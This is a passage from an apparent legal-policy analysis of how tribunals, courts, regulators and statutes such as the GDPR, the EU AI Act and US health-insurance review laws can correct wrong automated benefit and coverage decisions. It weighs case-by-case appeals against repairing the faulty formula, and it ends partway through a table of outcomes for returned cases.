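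Their other example is a widow who says that military service caused her husband's cancer. The Board of Veterans' Appeals refuses her claim because he was never exposed to radiation. Her new lawyer then finds strong medical evidence, already in the file, that his symptoms began while he was serving. Nobody disputes the policy of paying for illnesses that begin in service, so Ridgway and Ames see no reason to make her wait for the Board to consider that evidence. They based the example on a real case, *Byron v. Shinseki*, but there Moore wrote for a federal appeal court that the Board should find such facts first. Ridgway and Ames accept that judges would have to overrule that decision before their approach could work.

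*Ventura* shows another limit on replacing decisions, because a finding about safety in Guatemala could affect many asylum seekers. Ridgway and Ames leave such questions to agencies. They also concede that it is less clear who should decide when a finding about one case depends on a judgment about what is reasonable or necessary.

The care-hours case involves more than one of these categories. Whether the claimant has seizures at night and whether someone has to be there when they happen are ordinary questions of fact. Whether the scheme should pay for a carer who mostly sits and waits could be a policy question, if the law leaves it open. The number of hours falls in between. A reviewer can determine it easily enough if the neurologist and a care assessor agree, but may otherwise have to invent a rule for converting seizures into hours that the agency would want to apply to everyone.

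Ridgway and Ames want a court to overturn a factual finding only when it has a "definite and firm conviction" that the finding is wrong, a much more cautious standard than an Australian tribunal applies. Under their approach, the court would also confirm more of the refusals it now sends back for better reasons.

Some American judges already decide cases themselves instead of sending them back. Walker (2015) read more than 400 published immigration appeals and found that courts tend to do this when they believe that the person deserves to win and that sending the case back would cause undue delay or let the person get lost in the process.

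### Expertise and consistency

Two judges in *Vavilov* objected that the majority had left courts too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own, according to *The Standard of Review* (2019), a summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff. The strength of that objection depends on who the reviewer is. A merits tribunal can hear from the neurologist and can include members with relevant professional experience. With an automated award, there may also be no expert judgment to replace, because no expert looked at the case before the letter went out.

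Lack of expertise is a bigger problem for a reviewer who sees only some of the cases and part of the evidence. Ridgway and Ames acknowledge this problem in the court they want to be bolder. None of its first judges had experience of deciding veterans' claims. Only refusals can reach the court, so its judges never see an ordinary successful claim, and since 2008 they have not received the agency's complete file. A judge in that position might recognise that 20 hours is too low without knowing whether 32 is normal. The Legal Action Group chapter treats missing evidence and the specialist knowledge of the panel below as reasons to order a rehearing, which seems right.

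Daly, in *The Vavilov Framework IV*, shares the worry that officials will take less care if they expect a court to fix their mistakes, and adds that courts that keep deciding cases themselves gradually take over the agencies' work. But Daly criticises *Vavilov* for paying too little attention to the rights of people whom an agency has deprived of a benefit. A reviewer can publish full reasons with the new decision, though nothing forces the agency to learn from them.

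Reviewers can also be inconsistent. Ridgway and Ames cite a large study that found veterans' judges differed widely in how readily they sent cases back, which counts against both remedies. Australia has tried to control the problem in several ways. When Drake's case returned to the tribunal, its president, Gerard Brennan, said it should ordinarily apply lawful government policy unless the result would be unjust. The guidance decisions under sections 109 and 110 of the 2024 Act are a fairly weak control, because a tribunal's decision remains valid even if the member ignored them.

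These controls work better for rules than for amounts. Two careful tribunal members could read the same letter and award 28 and 34 hours, whereas the agency's tool gives 20 hours to everyone with the same answers. That consistency does little for people who all need more than 20. But the objection about consistency holds for claimants who never appeal, because raising one person's award to 32 hours leaves theirs at 20.

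## The case for repairing the rule or model first

A tribunal can send a decision back or replace it only after somebody appeals, and most people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. Supporters of a third approach would therefore focus on repairing the form, rule or model that produced the mistake.

The idea goes back at least to the early 1970s, when Jerry Mashaw, an American law professor, studied agencies that decided welfare and disability claims in huge numbers. Claimants had a right to a hearing, but many knew too little about the programme to use it. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) describes what Mashaw called the "management side" of due process. An agency would set standards for accuracy and speed, audit its own decisions continually whether or not anyone complained, and retrain staff where it kept finding mistakes. Mashaw first proposed this in a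 1973 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body. ACUS's 2021 recommendation on quality checks also covers data analytics and AI.

Automation strengthens the argument, because a designer who leaves seizures off a form has in effect made a rule for everyone who fills it in, while a caseworker who overlooks them makes a mistake in one person's case. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, observed that automated systems combine individual decisions with rulemaking, which American law had handled through separate procedures. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, similarly argues that correcting social media platforms' errors one post at a time is too narrow, and that lawmakers should look at the design decisions made before any single post.

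### 300 corrections or 5,000

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions with its care-hours tool and gets 10,000 of them wrong. If 3% of the people with wrong decisions appeal, and a tribunal replaces all of those decisions with correct ones, it corrects 300. A change to the form that removes half the errors corrects 5,000. Appeals could match that only if half of the people with wrong decisions appealed and won.

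This comparison assumes that many errors share a cause. If the 10,000 errors came from 50 unrelated faults, each causing the same number, repairing one fault would correct 200 decisions, fewer than the appeals corrected. Errors probably share causes more often in an automated system than among human officials, because the system applies the same formula to everyone, but mistyped dates and lost letters can still affect people at random.

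If the agency changes the form after sending out its 100,000 letters, it may prevent 5,000 errors in the next 100,000 decisions, but the errors in the old awards will remain until somebody reopens them.

The figure of 300 may also understate the effect of appeals, since officials who expect outside review may take more care with every claimant. But appeals correct only the awards that are too low, because a claimant who needs 20 hours and receives 26 is unlikely to complain.

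### Who appeals

An appeal rate of 3% is low but plausible. Marcus and colleagues cite a 1965 study of several hundred people whom American welfare offices had refused, in which only two knew enough about the hearing process to use it.

More recent figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover, mainly to older Americans. The insurers often require patients to get permission before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals that year, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reviewed on appeal. Out of every 1,000 refusals, appeals changed about 93, and nobody challenged 885. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 885 probably included a smaller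 share of mistakes. But if even a quarter of them were wrong, that would be about 221 mistaken refusals, more than twice as many as appeals changed.

The largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the standard refusals appealed to them in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, but Medicaid managed care has no automatic outside review. A federal inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers check their refusals more closely. It isn't clear how many of the refusals involved AI, but KFF thinks AI and electronic systems partly explain why insurers typically answer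 within about a day. A reversal may mean only that the doctor left out a document the first time.

Low appeal rates would matter less if the people who appealed were typical, but Hausman (2016), in *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, shows that they can be far from typical. The study used records of more than 2 million American immigration cases from the early 1990s to 2014 and looked at people the government had not detained. Some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, yet the Board of Immigration Appeals was no more likely to reverse them.

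The explanation is that the Board saw mostly the cases of people who had lawyers, and could easily miss what was happening to everyone else. Harsh judges also tended to finish cases quickly, before the immigrant could find a lawyer or save enough to pay one, and immigrants without lawyers rarely appealed. Hausman called this a "one-two punch" in Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015). A tribunal that hears care-hours appeals might have the same problem if claimants with seizures found it especially hard to appeal.

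Access to lawyers and appeals has since worsened. According to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), about 32% of adults whose immigration cases finished in the 2026 fiscal year had a lawyer. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the government has sharply increased appeal fees and in 2025 cut the Board from 28 members to 15. A government can thus reduce the number of errors that appeals correct without making fewer errors.

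### One ruling for many people

A lead case is the smallest step beyond an individual appeal. Rule 18 of the procedure rules for Britain's social security tribunal lets the tribunal choose one appeal, pause others that raise the same issue, and bind them to the result. A party can still argue that its own case is different. This saves time, but it helps only people who have already appealed. A precedent, such as the Board's asylum ruling in *Jian Hui Shao*, can also help people who would never have appealed. Judges can apply a precedent the next day, but the care-hours tool will keep producing 20 hours until somebody reprograms it.

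*Statistical Adjudication* discusses a bolder method, in which a court decides a whole group of similar cases from a random sample of them. According to Abramowicz (2025), in *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications*, the US Supreme Court has largely ruled this out because it wants evidence about each person. Such evidence might matter in the care-hours case. If a sample of claimants with seizures needed nine extra hours on average, adding nine to every award would still leave this claimant three hours short and give others more than they need.

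A court can also make an agency reopen a whole class of old decisions. The US Social Security Administration used to decide disabled children's claims by comparing each child's condition with a fixed list. Adults who failed a similar test could still get an individual assessment, but children couldn't. This fault was much like the missing field for seizures. In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the practice was unlawful. A settlement then required the agency to offer new decisions to hundreds of thousands of children it had refused since 1980, including those whose families had never appealed.

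An order to replace the tool can be harder to enforce. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes about AI and algorithms, including one over the formula that Idaho used to set disabled people's care budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret. The claimants argued instead that they had no meaningful chance to contest cuts to their budgets, and in 2017 they won a court-backed settlement that required a replacement. Nine years later, in 2026, the state still had not fully put the replacement in place. Anyone who wants the rule repaired before a reviewer decides individual cases has to explain how claimants would manage during a delay that long.

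### Audits and deletion orders

Outside auditors can investigate without waiting for a complaint. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that two recent reports by the inspector general of the US health department found unusually high refusal rates in Medicare Advantage for some of the care that patients need after leaving hospital. A regulator can use a high refusal rate to decide which files to open, though it doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong.

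Hausman proposes that the Board of Immigration Appeals review a random sample of cases as well as appealed cases. The social security agency's Appeals Council already takes both random and targeted samples. But checking a sample doesn't guarantee better decisions. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, examined a programme at the Board of Veterans' Appeals in which staff lawyers checked a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions and sent memos about legal errors. The programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. It was an internal check on human judges, so an outside audit of a formula might do better, particularly if the auditor could require the agency to change the formula.

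Some regulators can order a company to stop using a system or delete it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, first ordered algorithms deleted in 2019. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes how the FTC made the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica delete personal data it had collected from consumers and any algorithms derived from that data.

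In 2023 the FTC used the remedy against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* reports that an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and that a single uploaded photograph led to more than 1,000 alerts in about two months. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for five years, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The FTC also required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition* reports that Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier. If it had stopped by then, the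 order's main effect was to keep the company from bringing the system back.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2026) argues that deletion is often the wrong remedy. Deletion makes most sense when a company built a model from data it had no right to use. Regulators have since extended it to models whose use causes harm, where a repair or a limit on use might be enough. That criticism seems right for the care-hours tool, because most of its awards may be correct and deleting it would leave the agency with no quick way to make new ones.

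### What single cases still do

A repair may do nothing for the person who complained. The Rite Aid settlement included no payment to the girl or her mother, who had missed work because her daughter was so upset. Pi and colleagues give a similar example from Character.AI, a chatbot company that restricted minors' access to its chats before courts had resolved any of the lawsuits about harm to teenagers.

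An agency can also treat compensation as a way to keep using a faulty system, which supports the argument for repair. When Arkansas introduced an algorithm to allocate home care, nearly half of recipients lost substantial hours. The state gave some people back pay but resisted auditing or withdrawing the algorithm, and withdrew it only after lawsuits and public protest. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government kept raising debts by a method that tribunal members had already rejected in individual cases.

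But someone has to notice the fault first, often through an appeal. An auditor who reruns the care-hours form will get 20 every time and may conclude that the tool works. To discover the missing field, the auditor would have to compare the award with the claimant's needs, as a tribunal does when it reads the neurologist's letter. Random audits can do this too if auditors interview people and read their medical records, but that costs much more than checking the formula's arithmetic.

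A single case can also provide the first evidence for a wider order. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its recruitment software to reject older applicants. According to the commission's complaint, one rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a later date of birth and received an interview offer. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) emphasises the other evidence, the pattern of rejections across many applicants. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

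Getting such evidence is usually difficult. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms, 120 of which had ended. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 finished cases in which they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in only 1 of the 11 in which they had none. Stewart warns that the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways, so better access might raise success rates by much less than this gap suggests. Still, it is hard to see how a court could order an agency to repair a formula that no outsider has been able to test.

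One successful appeal would prove that the care-hours form has no place for seizures, but it would not show how many other people the omission affects or how many hours a new field should add. To find out, the agency could manually assess a sample of claimants whose doctors mention seizures. Meanwhile, the tribunal can award 32 hours to the claimant who appealed. Marcus and colleagues favour a similar combination in the courts. They would keep the existing right to a hearing and add active judges and system-wide monitoring.

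## What current laws let a reviewer of an automated decision do

Most of the courts and tribunals described so far had their powers long before agencies automated any decisions. Legislators have since passed laws specifically about automated decisions, and these mostly provide for a review by the organisation that made the decision.

The table compares six laws that cover automated decisions: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), AI Act and Platform Work Directive, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, California's rules on automated decisions, and a Colorado law due to take effect in January 2027. The last row covers the American system for disputes with health insurers, which isn't an AI law but lets an outside reviewer overrule the insurer.

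| Law | Who looks again | Can they change the result? | By when | Must the system change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same organisation | Yes | One month, or three in complex cases | Not because one person wins |
| UK Act, section 80 | The same organisation | Yes, in practice | No deadline in the section | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | Staff overseeing the system; no appeal | Staff can override an output | No deadline | Not under these articles |
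| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The same platform | Yes, and it must if the decision infringed the worker's rights | Two weeks | Yes, where appropriate |
| California | The same business, if it chooses to offer an appeal | Yes | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | No |
| Colorado | The same business, in some cases | Yes, by reconsidering | State rules due before 2027 | No |
| US health insurance | An independent medical reviewer | Yes, and the result binds the insurer | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent | No |

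### Human intervention under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person express a view, contest the decision and obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, so it is usually the original decision-maker.

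The article doesn't specify what this human may do. *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, says the reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". But this authority doesn't oblige the reviewer to change an award, so the care-hours agency could still confirm 20 hours.

A person who is still unhappy can complain to a data protection regulator or go to court. The regulator can order an organisation to correct its data, change how it uses the data, or stop using it. These are substantial powers over the system, but they don't let the regulator replace a decision with its own, such as an award of 32 hours.

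### When one company scores and another decides

Many lenders buy a score from one company and then decide for themselves. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so she took the regulator to court.

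The German court had found that banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low. The Court of Justice held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise the credit agency would not have to explain its method, and the lender generally couldn't explain it.

The ruling extends review to the company that controls the scoring formula. This is useful if the score is based on a false entry, but a reviewer at SCHUFA can change only the score. The bank must then decide on the loan again, much as if a court had sent the case back. The care-hours claimant could be in the same position if the agency bought its figures from a contractor and nearly always followed them.

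The judgment also partly supports source correction. Where national law authorises an automated decision, as it would for the care-hours award, that law must require the organisation to minimise the risk of errors, correct inaccuracies and provide human intervention. This is a general duty to run the system carefully. It doesn't oblige the agency to add a field for seizures after one claimant's successful review.

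EU legislators are now arguing about Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the package would stop treating automated decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. Member states' governments restored the existing right in a May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). That draft would still make automation easier, because a company could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported that the European Parliament had yet to agree its own. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged, and the dispute has mostly been about when organisations may automate decisions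 rather than who should review them.

### Britain's right of challenge

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since rewritten Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions as long as they provide safeguards. In draft guidance quoted by Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, calls this a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, so the care-hours agency would need either the claimant's explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest.

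Section 80 requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller" and contest the result. It doesn't set a deadline for any of this or specify when the organisation has to change its decision, though ministers can add such details by regulation.

All of these rights apply only if the original decision had "no meaningful human involvement". An official who copies the figure of 20 hours from a screen into a letter probably isn't meaningfully involved, but the agency is the first to judge that. The ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. An agency that overestimates its officials' part in a decision may wrongly conclude that it doesn't have to offer a review.

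The Act lets the police and other law enforcement bodies withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with a human meaningfully involved. The reviewer still belongs to the same organisation, but the person affected doesn't have to request the review, which would help people who never appeal.

### The EU AI Act offers oversight and an explanation

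Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Among other things, the overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. This lets them prevent a bad decision, but the person affected can't demand that anybody do so.

Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the right to a new decision. For the care-hours claimant, an explanation might confirm that the tool had no information about seizures, which would be useful evidence in an appeal under another law. But the claimant might not get an explanation, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and a fixed formula written by officials may not count as AI.

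The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. It is less clear whether the postponement affects Article 86. That article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed.

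### A review that can reach the algorithm

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under Article 11, a worker can get an explanation of an automated decision, discuss it with a contact person at the platform, and ask for a review. The platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

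Article 11 also requires the platform to take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. None of the other laws in the table links one person's review so directly to fixing the system that made the decision. If the care-hours agency had the same duty, it would have to replace the award and then take steps to prevent the form from causing similar errors.

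But the platform does the reviewing, so it may never admit an infringement. A wrong decision also doesn't always infringe a right. If an app misreads a rider's location and offers the best shifts to somebody else, the rider loses money but may struggle to show a right to those shifts. A court could disagree with the platform, but a rider is unlikely to sue over one evening's work.

### California and Colorado

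In California, consumers can normally opt out of automated technology for a significant decision, such as one about a loan or a job. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to "a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision", according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, but businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

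The reference to authority is more explicit than anything in the GDPR's text, and it rules out a help desk that can only read the result back to the customer. The reviewer still works for the business, however. A business can also avoid the rules altogether by involving a human in the original decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that this person must know how to interpret the output, weigh it with other information, and have authority to change the decision. That standard seems reasonable, but someone outside the business would find it hard to check.

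Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further. It would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. The state replaced it on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to start, so it never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Those assessments were one of the few duties that might have led a company to find a missing field before anyone complained.

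Colorado's new law keeps a right to human review of adverse decisions. It covers insurance and public benefits, which California's rules do not (DLA Piper, 2026), so it could apply to a care-hours tool. The privacy group EPIC criticizes the law for giving human review only in some cases, exempting many industries and leaving enforcement entirely to the state attorney general, which means a claimant whose request for review goes unanswered can't sue under it. The start date of 1 January 2027 could also change because of a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

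### Why outsiders are rare in these laws

All six laws therefore leave any review to the original decision-maker, and none creates an outside reviewer who can replace the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act provides outside dispute bodies for users of online platforms, but these bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms.

This matters less to people who already had a right of appeal, because the new laws add to older rights. If the care-hours claimant could already go to a merits tribunal, they still can, and the tribunal can still award 32 hours unless the law ties it to the agency's tool, as may happen under Australia's disability legislation. It matters more to somebody refused a loan or a job. They may be able to sue for discrimination or misuse of data, but often no outsider can decide the application again.

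There is a decent reason for the gap. A disabled person is entitled to the care they need, so a reviewer can work out the right number of hours. A bank usually has no duty to lend to anybody, and two careful banks could reach different answers about the same applicant. An outsider who ordered the loan would also make the bank bear the risk that the borrower doesn't repay. So it may make more sense to let an outsider correct the data and make the bank decide again. The argument is much weaker when a private company has already promised to pay for something, as an insurer has.

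### How outside review of health insurers works

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave most Americans with private health insurance a right to outside review. States run some of the schemes and the details vary, but most follow a similar procedure.

1. The insurer refuses to cover a treatment and explains why in writing. The patient has 180 days to appeal to the insurer.
2. The insurer reviews its own decision, normally within 30 days if the patient is still waiting for the treatment.
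3. If the insurer refuses again, the patient has four months to request an outside review. The dispute must usually involve medical judgment, such as whether a treatment is necessary or experimental.
4. An accredited independent review organisation takes the case. Random selection or rotation prevents the insurer from picking a favourite. The patient can send new evidence, which the insurer also sees, and the insurer can still change its mind.
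5. A medical expert decides afresh, without having to defer to the insurer. The deadline is 45 days, or 72 hours in an urgent case. If the patient wins, the insurer must provide the cover straight away.

This procedure is much closer to Australian merits review than to anything in the AI laws. If the care-hours claimant had the same right, a neurologist with no connection to the agency could read the medical evidence and decide whether the claimant needed someone there at night. The insurer still reviews its own decision first, which saves the outside reviewer's time when the insurer was only missing a document. But a patient in an urgent case can ask for both reviews at once.

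The right to review also doesn't depend on whether the insurer's decision came from a doctor, a formula or a model. A patient has to show only that the insurer refused a treatment on medical grounds, and the expert can then compare the refusal with the patient's records. Under the GDPR or the UK Act, by contrast, the claimant may first have to show that no human was meaningfully involved, using facts that only the organisation knows.

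### Few patients get that far

The system's weakness is that people seldom use it. According to KFF, insurers on the federal marketplace refused nearly one in five in-network claims in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those refusals, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals they reviewed. At those rates, fewer than 560 of every 100,000 refusals would have reached the stage at which a patient normally becomes eligible for outside review, and many of those patients presumably didn't request it.

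In California, roughly seven in ten patients who have sought independent medical review through the state's Department of Managed Health Care in recent years have received the treatment they wanted. That figure includes cases in which the insurer gave way before the expert decided, so the prospect of outside review seems to lead insurers to reverse some refusals. Like other appeal figures, it is weak evidence about the refusals that nobody challenged. Even the automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage begins only after somebody has appealed to the insurer.

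It is harder to say how many refusals involve an algorithm. In a survey published in 2025 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, 84% of health insurers said they used AI or machine learning, but that includes uses such as fraud detection, which may have nothing to do with refusing treatment.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had used a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system was simple sorting software and that the report misrepresented it. If the 1.2-second figure is right, a doctor signed every refusal without having time to read the file, so it is unclear whether a law limited to "solely" automated decisions would apply.

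UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of patients' appeals against refusals based on the tool succeeded. The company denies using it to make coverage decisions. In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company automated more of the process. This doesn't prove that automation caused the rise or that the additional refusals were wrong.

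Regulators have started to restrict how insurers make the initial decision. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances rather than rely on an algorithm's prediction alone, and since January 2025 California has required a licensed professional to make decisions about medical necessity. But insurers generally don't have to report which refusals involved an algorithm, so nobody can check whether outside reviewers overturn those refusals more or less often than others. A reviewer who orders an insurer to pay for three more weeks of nursing care may not know that a model predicted the patient would need two, and even a reviewer who knows has no power to change the model.

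## Whether cases sent back come out differently

Critics of judicial review often assume that an agency told to decide again will find a lawful way to give the same answer. The British government shared this assumption when it changed the law in 2015 to make courts refuse a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the error. If the critics are right, sending a case back usually makes the claimant wait a long time for the same answer, and a reviewer who can see the right answer should give it instead.

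Researchers have tested the assumption by following returned cases in England and Wales, in Australia, and in the American systems for disability benefits, immigration and veterans' benefits. People rather than formulas made the decisions in these studies, so applying the results to the care-hours tool requires some caution.

### How often the second decision is better

*The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* (Bondy, Platt and Sunkin, 2015) began with 502 judicial review judgments from England and Wales. Claimants' solicitors filled in questionnaires about 198 of the cases. In 43 of them, a court had quashed a public body's decision or declared it unlawful. By the time the solicitors replied, the public body had decided again in 34 cases, and in 30 of these the new decision favoured the claimant. Even if the other nine had all gone against the claimant, claimants would have won in 70%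 of the 43 cases.

Seven of the 43 cases were about community care, so they are the closest real parallel to the care-hours claimant's case. New decisions across the 43 cases included a fresh needs assessment with a dedicated social worker, a larger budget for a care plan, and continued respite care at the right level.

These results are striking, but the sample is small. They also rely on solicitors' accounts of cases they won, and solicitors aren't neutral about those. The researchers defined a favourable outcome fairly broadly, counting a fresh inquest into a death in custody and an environmental impact assessment, either of which could still have disappointed the claimant. In two of the four cases where the public body made the same decision again, it first complied with its equality duties, which is roughly what the critics predict.

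In *Judicial review outcomes*, Creyke and McMillan studied Australian agency decisions that the Federal Court had set aside. Bondy and colleagues report that about 60% of the applicants eventually got a favourable outcome. They also cite a 1990 American study in which 40% of returned cases led to major changes in the challenger's favour.

By far the largest set of cases comes from American disability benefits. A claimant refused by the Social Security Administration can get a hearing before one of the agency's own judges and, after a further internal appeal, go to a federal trial court. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed about 57,000 claims that these courts sent back between 1995 and 2005. GAO's *Disability Programs* (2007) reports that the agency then awarded benefits in 66% of them, refused 30% and dismissed 5%. Officials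 told the auditors that the original judge generally heard the case again. Most of these claimants therefore seem to have won before a judge who had already refused them, which is evidence against the idea that agencies simply repeat their decisions.

The immigration results are more mixed. Walker and Saywell asked the government for its new decisions in 239 cases that appeal courts had sent back. The copies were so heavily redacted that the researchers had to match them to the court rulings by comparing dates and facts, and they succeeded in 213 cases. The immigrant won at least some relief in 108 of these (50.7%) and lost in 44 (20.7%). Nine of the 44 lost because they missed a hearing.

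The other 61 cases are harder to classify. Immigration judges closed or ended 34 of them, sometimes because the person had found another way to stay, left the country or died. Another 20 were still waiting for an immigration judge when the government released the records. The Board of Immigration Appeals discussed the court's reasoning in 168 of the 213 cases, so it seems to have read what the courts wrote. Walker and Saywell call the study exploratory and warn against generalising from it.

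### Veterans who are sent back twice

The American veterans' system looks much worse. Ridgway and Ames report what happened to every appeal that the veterans' court sent back to the Board of Veterans' Appeals between 1 January and 3 March 2011. These appeals contained 225 issues, because one veteran may claim for several disabilities at once. The Board immediately granted 15% of the issues in full or in part and refused 9%. It sent the remaining 76% back down to the local offices that first handle claims, to gather more evidence.

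One reason cases are sent back a second time is that the agency generally has to collect any treatment records created since its last decision. A veteran who keeps seeing a doctor during a long appeal creates new records, which can delay the case further.

The agency eventually granted 92 of the 225 issues, or 41%. Only 32 of those grants, 14.22% of all the issues, relied on evidence already in the file when the Board first refused. The other 60 relied on evidence that arrived later. Ridgway and Ames put more weight on the 32 because, in their view, only those show the court correcting a mistake by the Board. They think that in the other 60 the court mainly kept the file open for longer.

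That is a narrow test of success, because a veteran who wins on a new medical report still wins. The report may also have been missing because the agency failed in its duty to help find it. But such failures made up less than a fifth of the recorded reasons for sending cases back in 2011, so they probably explain only some of the 60 later grants.

The choice of test changes the overall result considerably. Ridgway and Ames apply their 14.22% to a year's work by the court's eight active judges and estimate that the court's finding of an error led directly to an award on about 6.5% of the 2,759 issues before it. Leaving out the issues that veterans abandoned or the court dismissed raises the figure to about 9%. Also counting every eventual grant, at the 41% rate from 2011, raises it to about 24%.

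The Board's figures support the more pessimistic reading. From 2005 to 2016 it granted between about 12% and 15% of issues every year, leaving aside requests to reopen old claims. Between 2009 and 2016 the share it refused fell from 45% to 24%, while the share it sent back to local offices rose from 37% to 54%. So the Board was sending back issues it would once have refused, without granting any more claims. Nearly 80% of the issues it sent back returned to the Board, which then granted them no more often than other issues.

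Ridgway and Ames acknowledge that the Board's database doesn't record what happened to the fifth of issues that never came back. Some of the veterans involved won at the local office, while others gave up or died. The easiest wins would therefore tend to be missing from the Board's figures, which makes sending cases back look less useful than it was.

Congress redesigned the veterans' appeal system in 2017. Since 2019, veterans who disagree with a decision have been able to choose a review by a more senior official, a new claim with new evidence, or an appeal to the Board. The figures above describe the old system, and the rate of repeated returns may well have changed since.

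### Comparing the results with ordinary odds

The programmes differ in how often people win overall, so a success rate of 66% or 15% can't be judged high or low on its own. The last column of this table gives the nearest available comparison for each group.

| Study | Returned cases followed | Claimant won after the return | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (Bondy and colleagues) | 43, of which 34 had a new decision | 88% of the 34 | None for new decisions |
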